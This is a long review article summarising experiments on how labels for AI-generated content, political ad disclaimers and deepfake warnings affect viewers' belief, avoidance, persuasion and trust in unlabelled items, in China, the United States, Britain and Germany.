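Platforms often don't know whether AI made an item, so China's rules require a different alert for suspected AI content. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of expressing that doubt in a label, in two experiments with 760 Chinese internet users. Participants watched three short videos with "Content generated by AI", "Suspected AI, please verify" or no label under the title.

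The researchers measured avoidance, not whether viewers believed the videos. Participants rated statements such as "I will refuse to accept some similar content on social media" on a scale from 1 to 7. In an experiment modelled on the video site Bilibili, avoidance averaged 3.37 without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the doubtful one. The doubtful label raised avoidance by 0.57 SD compared with no label, while the clear label's effect could have been due to chance. In an experiment modelled on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, the doubtful label raised avoidance by 0.88 SD, from 3.23 to 4.45, and the clear one again made no detectable difference. Avoidance was also higher when the labels did not match how the videos had been made.

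Gong and colleagues attribute this avoidance to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting ideas. When a label casts doubt on a video that looks real, scrolling away ends the conflict without the effort of checking. Participants who reported more discomfort also reported more avoidance. However, the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the levels of discomfort, so something else could have caused both. One of the three discomfort questions asked whether the label made people uncomfortable, so the measure of discomfort overlaps with the reaction it is meant to explain.

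Unlike the clear label, the doubtful one left the origin uncertain and also gave the viewer a task. People may have disliked the task. Either way, the researchers advise platforms to label only when they are confident and to rely on provenance data where they can. Viewers would then see clearer labels but fewer of them, because items that a detector merely suspects would carry none. If a suspected video is in fact fake, it is not clear that scrolling past it harms the viewer.

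### Disclaimers on campaign advertisements

American states have written their own label wording into law. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, more than 30 had passed a law on AI-generated media that applies to political advertising by June 2026, most often requiring a disclaimer.

In 2024, Scott Brennen and his team at New York University tested the AI disclaimers that Michigan and Florida require on political ads. Michigan's describes the video as "manipulated by technical means" and warns that it shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". Florida's discloses that the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI. Michigan requires its disclaimer only on deceptive uses of AI, while Florida requires its disclaimer on all uses. Brennen told McCarty Carino (2024), in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, that participants watched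 two ads for invented candidates in invented county races, with one of the two disclaimers or none. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports a sample of about a thousand.

The labels made people think slightly worse of the candidate who ran the advertisement. This effect appeared for candidates of the viewer's own party and for those without a party, but not for opponents. Brennen thought viewers already rated opponents too low for the ratings to fall further. In attack advertisements, the label made viewers think less of the attacker but did not improve their opinion of the person attacked.

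Brennen reported that a label's wording affected which technology people thought had produced the advertisement. People who saw Michigan's text mostly chose things like video editing, as did people who saw no label. Only an explicit mention of AI made them think of AI. This fits what Epstein's group had found about the word "manipulated", and it means that Michigan's disclaimer can warn viewers of deception while leaving them wrong about how it was done.

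The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation made two versions of an advertisement for a mock mayoral election with the same script, one conventional and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. It showed each with and without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", the most generic text it found in state law. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, viewers who rated the advertisement moment by moment approved of it much less as soon as the line appeared, and they also paid closer attention. Trust fell even when the advertisement contained no AI.

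Consultants who make such advertisements have an interest in showing that disclaimers hurt the advertiser, and the foundation's summary, *Disclosed but Not Understood* (2026), presents the work as research by the people who create and test political messages. The result on the AI-free version is still useful because it shows that the words did damage even without anything suspicious in the picture. But "manipulated or generated" combines an accusation with a description of process, so the test can't separate their effects.

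AI labels seem to pose less risk to commercial advertisers. Duane Varan, who runs the research firm MediaScience, told TV Tech that disclosure does not hurt a good advertisement (*Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*). In the same study, 42% of respondents preferred an icon to text, but the icon was the least effective at making people aware that AI had generated the advertisement.

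### Why studies disagree about whether wording matters

Wittenberg and colleagues found a difference between wordings in October 2023, and Brennen found one between Michigan's and Florida's wordings. Pawelczyk and colleagues found none between process-based and harm-based labels. Small samples may explain much of this disagreement. The October difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was 0.13 SD, and an experiment needs about 930 people per wording to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time. The October experiment had about 645 per wording and the Dutch experiment about 255. Both could reliably detect a difference of 0.25 SD but not one half that size, so experiments of this scale will sometimes find a real difference between wordings and sometimes miss it.

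People who never read a label can't respond to its words, which further shrinks the measured gap between wordings. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed the banner at first, and Brennen attributed his small effects partly to the many viewers who didn't notice the label. He repeated the point to Jackson (2026), adding that lawmakers should target deception regardless of the tool used. If half the viewers miss a banner, a gap of 0.26 SD among those who read it averages out to 0.13 SD across all viewers. Wording might therefore matter more when labels are bigger, which is one reason to read these results alongside those of Gamage and colleagues on label design.

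Researchers also disagree about which words represent process and which represent harm. "Manipulated" describes a process, but people hear it as an accusation. "Could mislead people" is openly about harm but is hedged. Comparing "AI-generated" with "manipulated" will probably show that harm-based wording is stronger, while comparing it with "could mislead people" may show no difference, as happened in December 2023.

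The experiments also measured different outcomes, including belief in a false claim, the wish to share it, trust in a candidate and the urge to scroll past. In Wittenberg's experiments, "AI-generated" affected belief but had no detectable effect on sharing. Viewers' initial beliefs can also limit a label's effect. The Dutch control group averaged 3.07 on a seven-point scale, so those viewers already leaned towards disbelief without a label, which left less room for any wording to lower their belief.

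Time may matter most. Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, when many Americans had little experience of generative AI, and they expected people might distinguish between labels more clearly as the technology became familiar. But viewers who see "AI" on holiday pictures and cat videos every day may stop treating it as a warning, which would make "manipulated" an even stronger warning by comparison.

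## Experiments on true claims, false claims and persuasion

Most of the wording experiments used only false posts, so the researchers could count any drop in belief as a success. Real feeds also carry true posts, and a label that lowers belief in those by the same amount makes people more doubtful but no better at telling true posts from false ones.

Discernment is the ability to tell true from false. Researchers measure it as average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. If viewers rate true posts at 0.70 and false posts at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.30. A label that lowers only the false average, to 0.35, widens the gap to 0.35 and improves discernment. A label that lowers both averages by 0.05 leaves the gap at 0.30 and produces only general doubt. The drops of 0.21 and 0.25 SD that Wittenberg and colleagues found for misleading pictures could reflect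 either effect.

### Headlines with the wrong author

For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) collected eight true headlines from mainstream American news outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking sites, then had ChatGPT write a second version of each from the full article. In late summer 2023, 1,976 Americans saw all 16 stories as Facebook posts with no named source, half in the human version and half in ChatGPT's. Some participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 6, and the rest rated how likely they were to share it.

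One group saw no labels. Three groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", one on every AI-written headline, one on half of the AI-written headlines, and one on half of the AI-written and half of the human-written headlines. The last group saw the label "False" on the false headlines.

The AI label lowered the accuracy rating of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points, and the effect was about the same for true and false ones. Human-written headlines that wrongly carried the label scored 0.12 to 0.20 points lower on accuracy and sharing combined, depending on the comparison. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points above false ones. The AI label left that gap roughly unchanged because it made participants slightly more doubtful of both.

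The "False" label lowered ratings about three and a half times as much as the AI label did, by 9.33 percentage points of the scale compared with 2.66. It also widened the gap between ratings of true and false headlines, because it appeared only on headlines that fact-checkers had already found false.

A less noticed result makes the penalty look more reasonable. When nobody saw a label, readers rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals, although both versions told the same story. The label removed almost exactly this advantage, which came from ChatGPT's phrasing and had nothing to do with truth.

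Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment in March 2024, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find out why readers gave labelled headlines lower ratings. Some participants first read a definition of the label. The label had no detectable effect when the definition said that a journalist wrote the article and AI only improved its style, or that AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. When the definition said that AI picked the topic and wrote everything, ratings fell by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point fall among readers who got no definition. Readers who aren't told what the label means seem to assume the most extreme meaning. A newspaper that labels a story after using AI only to improve the style may therefore lose trust over something it didn't do, unless it explains how it used AI.

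### A random sample of Britain

Altay and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, and these volunteers may react to technology differently from other people. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, avoided this problem with a random sample of 3,861 British adults drawn from the national list of postal addresses. In mid-2024 each participant read a news article, laid out like a BBC page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. For half of them the article ended with a round "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

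Both groups read the same article, but the label lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income did not change detectably (a difference of 0.022 points on a five-point scale), and neither did worry about online misinformation in general.

Wang and colleagues also gave a random half of the sample a short introduction to generative AI before the article. They expected it to strengthen the reaction to the label, but it weakened it. The two halves were nearly equal in size, so the reported figures imply that the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people without the introduction and about 0.08 among people with it. The researchers suggest that a neutral description made AI writing seem normal. The result needs repeating because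 they had predicted the reverse, but it agrees with the second experiment on headlines, where people also penalised the label less when they knew more about what it refers to. It also means that the British figure may already be out of date, because 53% of that sample had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure.

The British study used only one article, so it could not measure discernment. But its results make it unlikely that the loss of accuracy occurs only among paid volunteers.

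### False posts that gained from a label

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) found a worse pattern than general doubt, which would at least lower belief in falsehoods. Between March and May 2024, 433 people in China read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of Weibo, a Chinese network similar to X. The researchers took articles in which an official Chinese platform had debunked rumours, and had GPT-4 turn some into accurate popular-science posts and others into pseudo-scientific posts that repeated the rumour. The survey software randomly decided whether each post carried a red line at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

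Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. The AI label lowered the rating of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised the rating of false posts by 0.71. Without labels, participants rated accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. With labels, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance, so they could no longer tell the two apart.

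Three other experiments found the opposite for false items, a drop in belief:

| Study | Country | Labelled items | False items | True items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | United States | pictures in posts | −0.21 and −0.25 SD | none shown |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Germany | pictures in posts | −0.27 SD | none labelled |
| Altay and Gilardi | United States | headlines | about −0.2 points of 6 | about −0.2 points of 6 |
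| Lin and Zhang | China | science posts | +0.71 points of 5 | −0.21 points of 5 |

In the German experiment, reported in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users a mix of news photographs and AI-made pictures in April 2025 and asked whether the events had really happened.

One obvious difference between the German and Chinese experiments is that one used pictures and the other used text. An AI label undermines a picture as evidence because a generated picture doesn't record a real event, but a paragraph about carcinogens in food is as likely to be true if a machine wrote it as if a person did. This could explain why a label has less effect on text, but it can't explain a gain of 0.71. Altay and Gilardi's false headlines were also text, and they lost credibility.

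Lin and Zhang favour a cultural explanation. Chinese media and officials present AI as a sign of national progress, so readers may take "generated by AI" to mean objective and accurate. That ought to help accurate posts too, but those lost credibility. Lin and Zhang therefore also suggest that people see AI as competent but cold, and that this view counts against AI when they judge how well a true post explains something. They offered this account after seeing the results, and their one direct measure of attitudes supports it only in part. For food safety, the label raised the credibility of false posts by 1.42 points among people with mild doubts about AI and by 0.69 among those with strong doubts. For disease prevention, attitudes to AI made no detectable difference to how the label affected false posts.

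Health may be an unusual subject, since readers can seldom check a medical claim themselves. But *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), which summarises the conflicting studies, reports that another health experiment, Li and Yang's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels* (2024), found no significant label effect overall.

Another possible explanation is that each participant saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side and could compare them. Some of Altay and Gilardi's groups also saw both, and labelled headlines scored lower there too. They cite earlier work by Longoni and colleagues, in which an AI label lowered the scores of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw one kind of label and by 3.63 when they saw both AI and human labels. Seeing both seems to enlarge the effect but doesn't reverse it.

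The setting of the Chinese experiment may matter more than any of these. Lin and Zhang told participants in advance that some posts were correct and some were not, and they removed user names, likes and comments, which left the red line as the most conspicuous clue. The word "detected" also suggests that someone had examined the post, so a reader could reasonably infer that the examiner had found nothing worse than AI authorship, though this is a guess that no one has tested. The researchers also used only four false posts, picked partly because 50 test readers found them unconvincing. Belief in such posts has little room to fall, and an oddity in one or two of them could move the average.

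No single difference between the experiments explains why their results conflict. Labels probably lower belief in false claims in most settings, since the experiments that found this effect had many more participants and false items. The evidence that labels also lower belief in true claims is stronger, because that effect appeared in America, Britain and China. Anyone planning to label Chinese health posts should still want the experiment repeated with a few dozen posts before assuming that the label is harmless.

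*Beyond "Made with AI"* also tested a way to improve discernment directly. It compared plain AI labels and unlabelled text with an indicator that, in one participant's description, included "a measurement of claims verified". Readers with the indicator separated true from false text better than readers with the plain label or no label. The paper attributes this to readers "trusting a verified attribute of the information". A plain AI label doesn't provide such an attribute, although false text with enough apparent support could still mislead readers who see the indicator.

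### Arguments that work whoever wrote them

Viewers can doubt an item and still be influenced by it, but most label experiments measure only doubt. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler point out in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers who assess deception by asking how credible an item is will miss false beliefs and changes in attitude.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured how much people changed their opinions. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support, from 0 to 100, for one of four proposals: research into geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for what users post. Each participant then read a short case for the proposal, written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. The researchers told a third of them that an expert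 AI model had written the text, a third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

Of the people told that AI wrote the message, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those told that a human wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose about as much with the AI label as without a label, with a difference of 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

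The interval around this null result rules out a label that cancels or halves the message's effect, but not one that removes up to 1.7 of the 9.7 points, nearly a fifth. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who had disbelieved the label, the AI label reduced support by 1.82 points relative to the human one, just short of statistical significance. Older participants reacted more, with a gap of 3.13 points. There may be a small penalty for AI authorship in this experiment, but only in comparison with text attributed to a named human expert. The penalty disappears in comparison with unlabelled text, which is how human-written text would appear under most labelling laws.

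The wording may also have made the AI seem more credible, because "expert AI model" is a recommendation as well as a disclosure. That might be why the label did not lower perceived accuracy here, although it did in the British study. The researchers also chose subjects on which few people hold firm views and asked GPT-4o for evidence and expert endorsement. Readers can weigh a good reason for paying college athletes without caring who wrote it, so on this view they were not wrong to ignore the label.

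*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review of AI in health communication, describes a finding by Ji and Zhang that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. The review also covers an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and reduced it more when participants thought they were talking to a person. In both cases, attributing the message to AI weakened a correction that a health department would want people to accept.

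### Confessions that nobody made

Unlike an argument, a video gives viewers a reason to believe something only if it recorded a real event. Once they know the video is fake, it gives them no reason to believe what it shows. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people reason that way.

Researchers made a one-minute video in which an invented local official, John Carter, appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. One version showed an actor, another was a deepfake with a second actor's face swapped in, and in a control version slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Some viewers first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that only asked them to be aware that deepfakes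 exist. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The fullest version of the experiment, in April 2023, had 275 American participants. Their average ratings were:

| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession covered by noise | none | −0.29 | 0.00 |
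| Deepfake | none | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | general | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | none | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | general | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | specific | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The deepfake without a warning raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about three fifths. That is a substantial effect for an AI label, but people who received this warning still rated Carter guiltier than people who never heard him confess.

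The specific warning convinced viewers that the video was fake and the general one did not, but the two lowered the guilt rating by almost the same amount. With 34 to 40 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the warnings. Viewers wrongly told that the genuine recording was a deepfake rated Carter almost a full point less guilty than viewers who got no warning (last row).

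In the first experiment, with 175 people, 75 were warned that the video was a deepfake, and 52 of them said they believed it was one. Of those 52, 28 still explained in their own words that Carter was guilty because of what the video contained. In the control group, only 12 out of 100 judged him guilty on the basis of the video. A third experiment used a fully AI-generated clip of a vegan influencer confessing that somebody had seen her eating meat. Half of the warned viewers who knew the clip was fake still relied on it.

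These viewers may have been answering a question about a story, since Carter is fictional whichever video they watched. People who watch a gangster film can think the gangster is guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this reading, although none of the written explanations showed confusion about the layers of fiction. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a similar pattern from a separate study in *Communication Research*. Deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

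A larger follow-up adds evidence that warnings have a partial effect. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness, talking on a podcast, named a local politician as the driver. Half of those viewers first saw a full-screen warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

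The warning reduced ratings of the politician's guilt by about 0.76 SD in the first experiment and 0.50 SD in the second, calculated from the published test statistics. Both are well above the 0.2 to 0.3 SD typical of labels on posts. But in the second experiment, every group that watched the video still rated the politician's guilt at least 1 SD higher than people who had only read about the accident. That includes viewers who got the warning and also heard that the witness had fraud convictions.

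Spearing and colleagues explain this through the continued influence effect, in which people go on using information after a credible correction. The deepfake gives viewers a culprit for the hit-and-run, and the warning removes him without giving them another. Many people prefer a doubtful answer to none, so they continue to suspect the politician. If this is right, a correction that named the real driver would reduce that suspicion more than a stronger warning would, but for most fakes nobody has the equivalent information.

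### What size can and can't add

These results limit what a size mandate could achieve, because viewers in some of the experiments had already noticed the label. In the study of policy messages, nearly 95% of readers given the AI label noticed and believed it, but it didn't change how much the messages persuaded them. Larger type could reach only the remaining 5% or so. In the hit-and-run experiments, the warning appeared alone on the screen for five seconds, making it more prominent than India's 10% band would have been. It had a larger effect than small banners do, but much of the fake's influence remained.

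Size matters more on a feed, where people do miss labels. If half of viewers overlook a small banner, a label that nobody could miss might double the average drop in belief, provided the people who would have missed the banner respond like those who noticed it. Spearing and colleagues recommend more visible labels for this reason.

But the same arithmetic applies to true items. If "AI-generated" lowers belief in an accurate headline by 0.2 points when some readers miss the label, it will lower belief further when they all notice it. A larger label would increase doubt about true and false items alike, and discernment would not change unless the wording or the choice of items to label also changed. With a band across a tenth of the flooded-station picture, more passengers would know that no camera took it, and they would be a little less sure of the flood whether or not the station was under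 water.

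## Experiments on the items left unlabelled

The flooded-station picture appears in a feed with hundreds of others, most of them unlabelled. If the implied truth effect extends to AI labels, seeing labelled pictures makes viewers trust the unlabelled ones more. To detect this, researchers have to compare ratings of the same unlabelled item with and without labelled items around it.

### Reasoning from a missing label

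Suppose a viewer thinks that AI made 30 of every 100 realistic pictures in her feed. Without labels, she should give any one of them a 70% chance of being a photograph. Now suppose the platform labels 90% of the AI pictures and never labels a photograph by mistake. It labels 27 of the 30, which leaves 73 unlabelled pictures, 70 of them photographs. She should now give an unlabelled picture a 70/73, or 96%, chance of being a photograph.

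Suppose 30 of 100 pictures are AI-generated and the other 70 are photographs. If the platform finds 30% of the AI pictures, it labels 9 and leaves 91 pictures unlabelled. The chance that an unlabelled picture is a photograph is then 70/91, or 77%. In general, if p is the share of photographs and c is label coverage, the chance is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)) by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. This is higher than p whenever c is above zero, so it is reasonable to trust unlabelled pictures a little more than if there were no labels.

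Viewers don't know c, because they can see which pictures a platform labelled but can't tell which AI pictures it missed. A viewer who assumes 90% coverage on a platform that manages 30% will think an unlabelled picture is 96% likely to be real, when the right figure is 77%. She expects about 4 AI pictures among the 91 unlabelled ones, but there are 21.

Even a viewer who knows what share of fakes are labelled will believe the unlabelled fakes more than before. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures are fake and labels cover 30% of the fakes. She then raises her estimate that any unlabelled picture is real from 70% to 77%, which makes her more accurate about the 70 real photographs and less accurate about the 21 unlabelled fakes.

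### Warnings on headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) worked out this reasoning for fact-checks in *The Implied Truth Effect*, before AI labels were common. In their model, a reader starts with some belief in a headline and guesses how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and how often they make mistakes. Whatever those values are, a warning lowers belief in the headline and the absence of a warning raises it. They then ran two experiments to test whether people respond this way.

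In the first experiment, in the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, half true and half invented. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the tag Facebook was then using, on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the rating of the headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised the rating of the untagged ones by 0.011. This rise was about a third the size of the drop, and it was similar for true headlines (from 0.530 to 0.542) and untagged false ones (from 0.220 to 0.229). When the researchers asked some of the warning group what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline.

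Both effects were tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. For the second experiment, in February 2019, Pennycook and colleagues stamped the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. They told 1,568 people who share political content on social media that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the 32 headlines they would see, then asked whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table shows the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

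| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | 40.9% | none | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", people became more willing to share all unstamped headlines. Pennycook and colleagues again estimated this side effect at roughly a third of the warning effect for true and false headlines combined. The ratio was higher for false headlines alone. Sharing fell by 13.7 points for stamped ones and rose by 6.4 points, nearly half as much, for unstamped ones.

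The "TRUE" stamps removed the problem because a missing stamp no longer suggested that a headline was true. In the second group, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp was good evidence of truth. In the third group, only eight headlines had no stamp, four true and four false. Participants seem to have reasoned this way. In the second group, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, although the instructions had explained that unchecked headlines would also go unstamped. In the third group, only 16.0% thought so.

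The third group shared unstamped headlines less often than the group without stamps did. The model predicts no change, so something besides accuracy must have influenced these decisions, perhaps worry about how friends would react to an unverified story. Sharing fell more for true headlines (5.7 points) than for false ones (2.9 points).

The more conspicuous mark probably enlarged both effects, since both were much bigger in the second experiment and the ratio between them stayed about the same. If AI labels behave similarly, a rule requiring larger labels would make viewers trust unlabelled items more as well as doubt labelled ones more. The comparison is loose, though, because the second experiment also used a different outcome measure, tagged a larger share of the false headlines and included an explanation of the policy.

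Pennycook and colleagues also pointed out that checking takes time. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook needed more than three days to tag an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. In that time, a false story could circulate untagged alongside older stories that had tags. AI labels that software adds from a file's metadata don't have this delay, but AI pictures that nobody labels keep the advantage of having no label indefinitely. Auditors have measured how often AI pictures actually get labelled.

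### AI labels in a German feed

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* suggested that AI labels might produce an "implied un-manipulated effect". Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for this implied authenticity effect in their German experiment.

One experiment used 12 posts in the style of Instagram, with blurred account names and no like counts. Six contained real photographs from the accounts of news outlets. The other six contained pictures made or altered with AI that fact-checkers at the German news agency dpa had exposed, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One third of the 877 participants saw no labels. The rest saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, and no labels on the other three. For some of these participants the label was "AI-generated", and for others it was "Misleading". The small print under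 both labels said that the post contained AI-generated media, which may be one reason they had the same effect.

The table gives the changes in perceived authenticity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Picture | Change in perceived authenticity |
|---|---|
| AI picture labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI picture labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled pictures, after seeing a label | +0.019 |
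| Unlabelled real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI pictures only | +0.011 (could be chance) |

The overall rise of 0.019 equals 0.057 SD (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100), about one fifth the size of the direct effect. Half of all the posts and six of the nine unlabelled ones were real, so an undecided participant who knew the design should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post was real from 50% to 67%. The actual rise of about two points suggests that people judged mostly by the pictures and their prior knowledge.

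Some of the 0.019 could come from people growing more trusting, or more careless, as the survey goes on. The researchers counted a rating as exposed only if the participant had already seen a label, so exposed ratings come later in the sequence on average. Their published model doesn't adjust for a post's position.

The split between real and AI pictures matters more for policy, because critics of partial labelling worry that unlabelled fakes gain credibility. In this experiment, only real photographs clearly gained credibility, and viewers were right to believe those more. Participants who saw labels became better at telling photographs from AI pictures, since they rated the photographs higher and the labelled AI pictures much lower.

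But the experiment doesn't show that unlabelled AI pictures are unaffected either. The rises for photographs and AI pictures differed by 0.012, with a standard error (a measure of likely sampling error) of 0.013, so the true effects could easily be equal. Pawelczyk and colleagues planned their sample to detect changes of about 15 percentage points, eight times the size of the spillover they found. They also had fewer ratings of unlabelled AI pictures, roughly 3,500 against 5,262 for photographs, because labels covered half of the AI pictures in two of the three groups. They call the evidence for a difference weak and ask for larger samples.

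The choice of fakes may also have hidden an effect. Without labels, the real photographs averaged about 0.63 and the AI pictures about 0.27, with one AI picture, of British police and imams, scoring only 0.11. People who have already spotted a fake have little reason to reconsider because it lacks a label. The participants were also young and skilled. Their average age was 31, only 20 were aged 55 or over, and they averaged 4.3 out of 5 for internet skills. A fake that looked as convincing as the photographs, shown to less practised viewers, might gain as much as the photographs did. This is a guess, but it seems a better basis for policy than the 0.011, because generators keep improving.

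Other experiments disagree about the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people in total evaluated political news posts. Seeing labels on some AI content made unlabelled content seem more authentic, which matches the German result in a sample more than 12 times as large. *It Works When It Works*, by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, found only limited evidence that labels lead people to think humans made later, unlabelled AI pictures. In their analysis, the total effect was near zero because earlier labels made an unlabelled picture seem more authentic by implication but also made people more suspicious in general, and the two reactions cancelled out.

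This may also explain why the German rise was so small. The balance between the two reactions could depend on the setting, since seeing three labels in 12 posts reminds a viewer that fakes are common. So the implied authenticity effect probably exists for pictures but is at most a fifth as large as the direct effect, and nobody has yet shown clearly that it makes unlabelled fakes more believable.

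### False captions on real photographs

Higher belief in real photographs can do harm when the caption is false, although Pawelczyk and colleagues treated this part of their result as harmless. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago in another city might be captioned as a recent local flood. A viewer who trusts the photograph more because it has no AI label may also trust the caption.

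Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested for this, beginning with five online focus groups between December 2024 and February 2025, with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Most participants liked the idea of AI labels but didn't expect them to be reliable. Most wanted platforms to label every AI picture and expected trouble if only some pictures had labels. Half thought an unlabelled AI picture was a worse error than a label on a real photograph, because people who see a wrongly labelled photograph can look for other pictures of the same event. One group disagreed about historical photographs, where a wrong label might lead people to doubt the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

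In the April 2025 survey, 1,354 people, about half of them American and half from EU countries, saw 24 news-like posts. Each post paired an AI or human-made picture with a true or false claim, with six posts for each of the four combinations. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as "Did a migrant mob storm a hospital in Birmingham, England?"

The control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of every AI picture. In a third group, two of every six AI pictures lacked the label, and two of every six human-made pictures wrongly had it. Both labelled groups learned beforehand that the platform used a system to label pictures that might come from AI.

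The researchers considered three possible responses to labels. People might think harder about all posts, or only about labelled ones, and either would improve their judgement. Or they might simply treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The results fitted the third possibility. The table shows how often a typical participant believed a typical claim. The percentages are approximate, calculated from the odds ratios in the published statistical model, and the last column combines both labelled groups.

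| Picture | Claim | No labels in use | Labels in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | false | 16% | 14% |
| AI | true | 45% | 40% |
| Human-made | false | 28% | 32% |
| Human-made | true | 35% | 36% |

The first three changes were statistically significant, and the last was not. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI pictures, as intended. But they also raised belief in false claims that came with human-made pictures by at least as much, and lowered belief in true claims illustrated by AI by about five points. The drop in belief in true claims matches the doubt about true headlines that Altay and Gilardi found. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports such a drop for political posts.

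Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured discernment with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory that is unaffected by a person's general tendency to answer yes or no. They took the share of true claims and the share of false claims each person accepted, converted both to positions on a bell curve, and subtracted the second from the first. A d′ of 0 means that someone accepts true and false claims equally often. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical participants were overall, that corresponds to accepting about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The loss is small and only just significant (p = 0.046), but labels are meant to protect people from being misled, and this is a change in the opposite direction.

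The group with wrong labels also relied on them. It accepted more of the false claims with AI pictures than the correctly labelled group did, as expected, since a third of those pictures had no warning. That comparison shows what people lose when a label is missing, but it can't show that people believe an unlabelled fake more than they would on a platform with no labels, which is the claim the German study left open.

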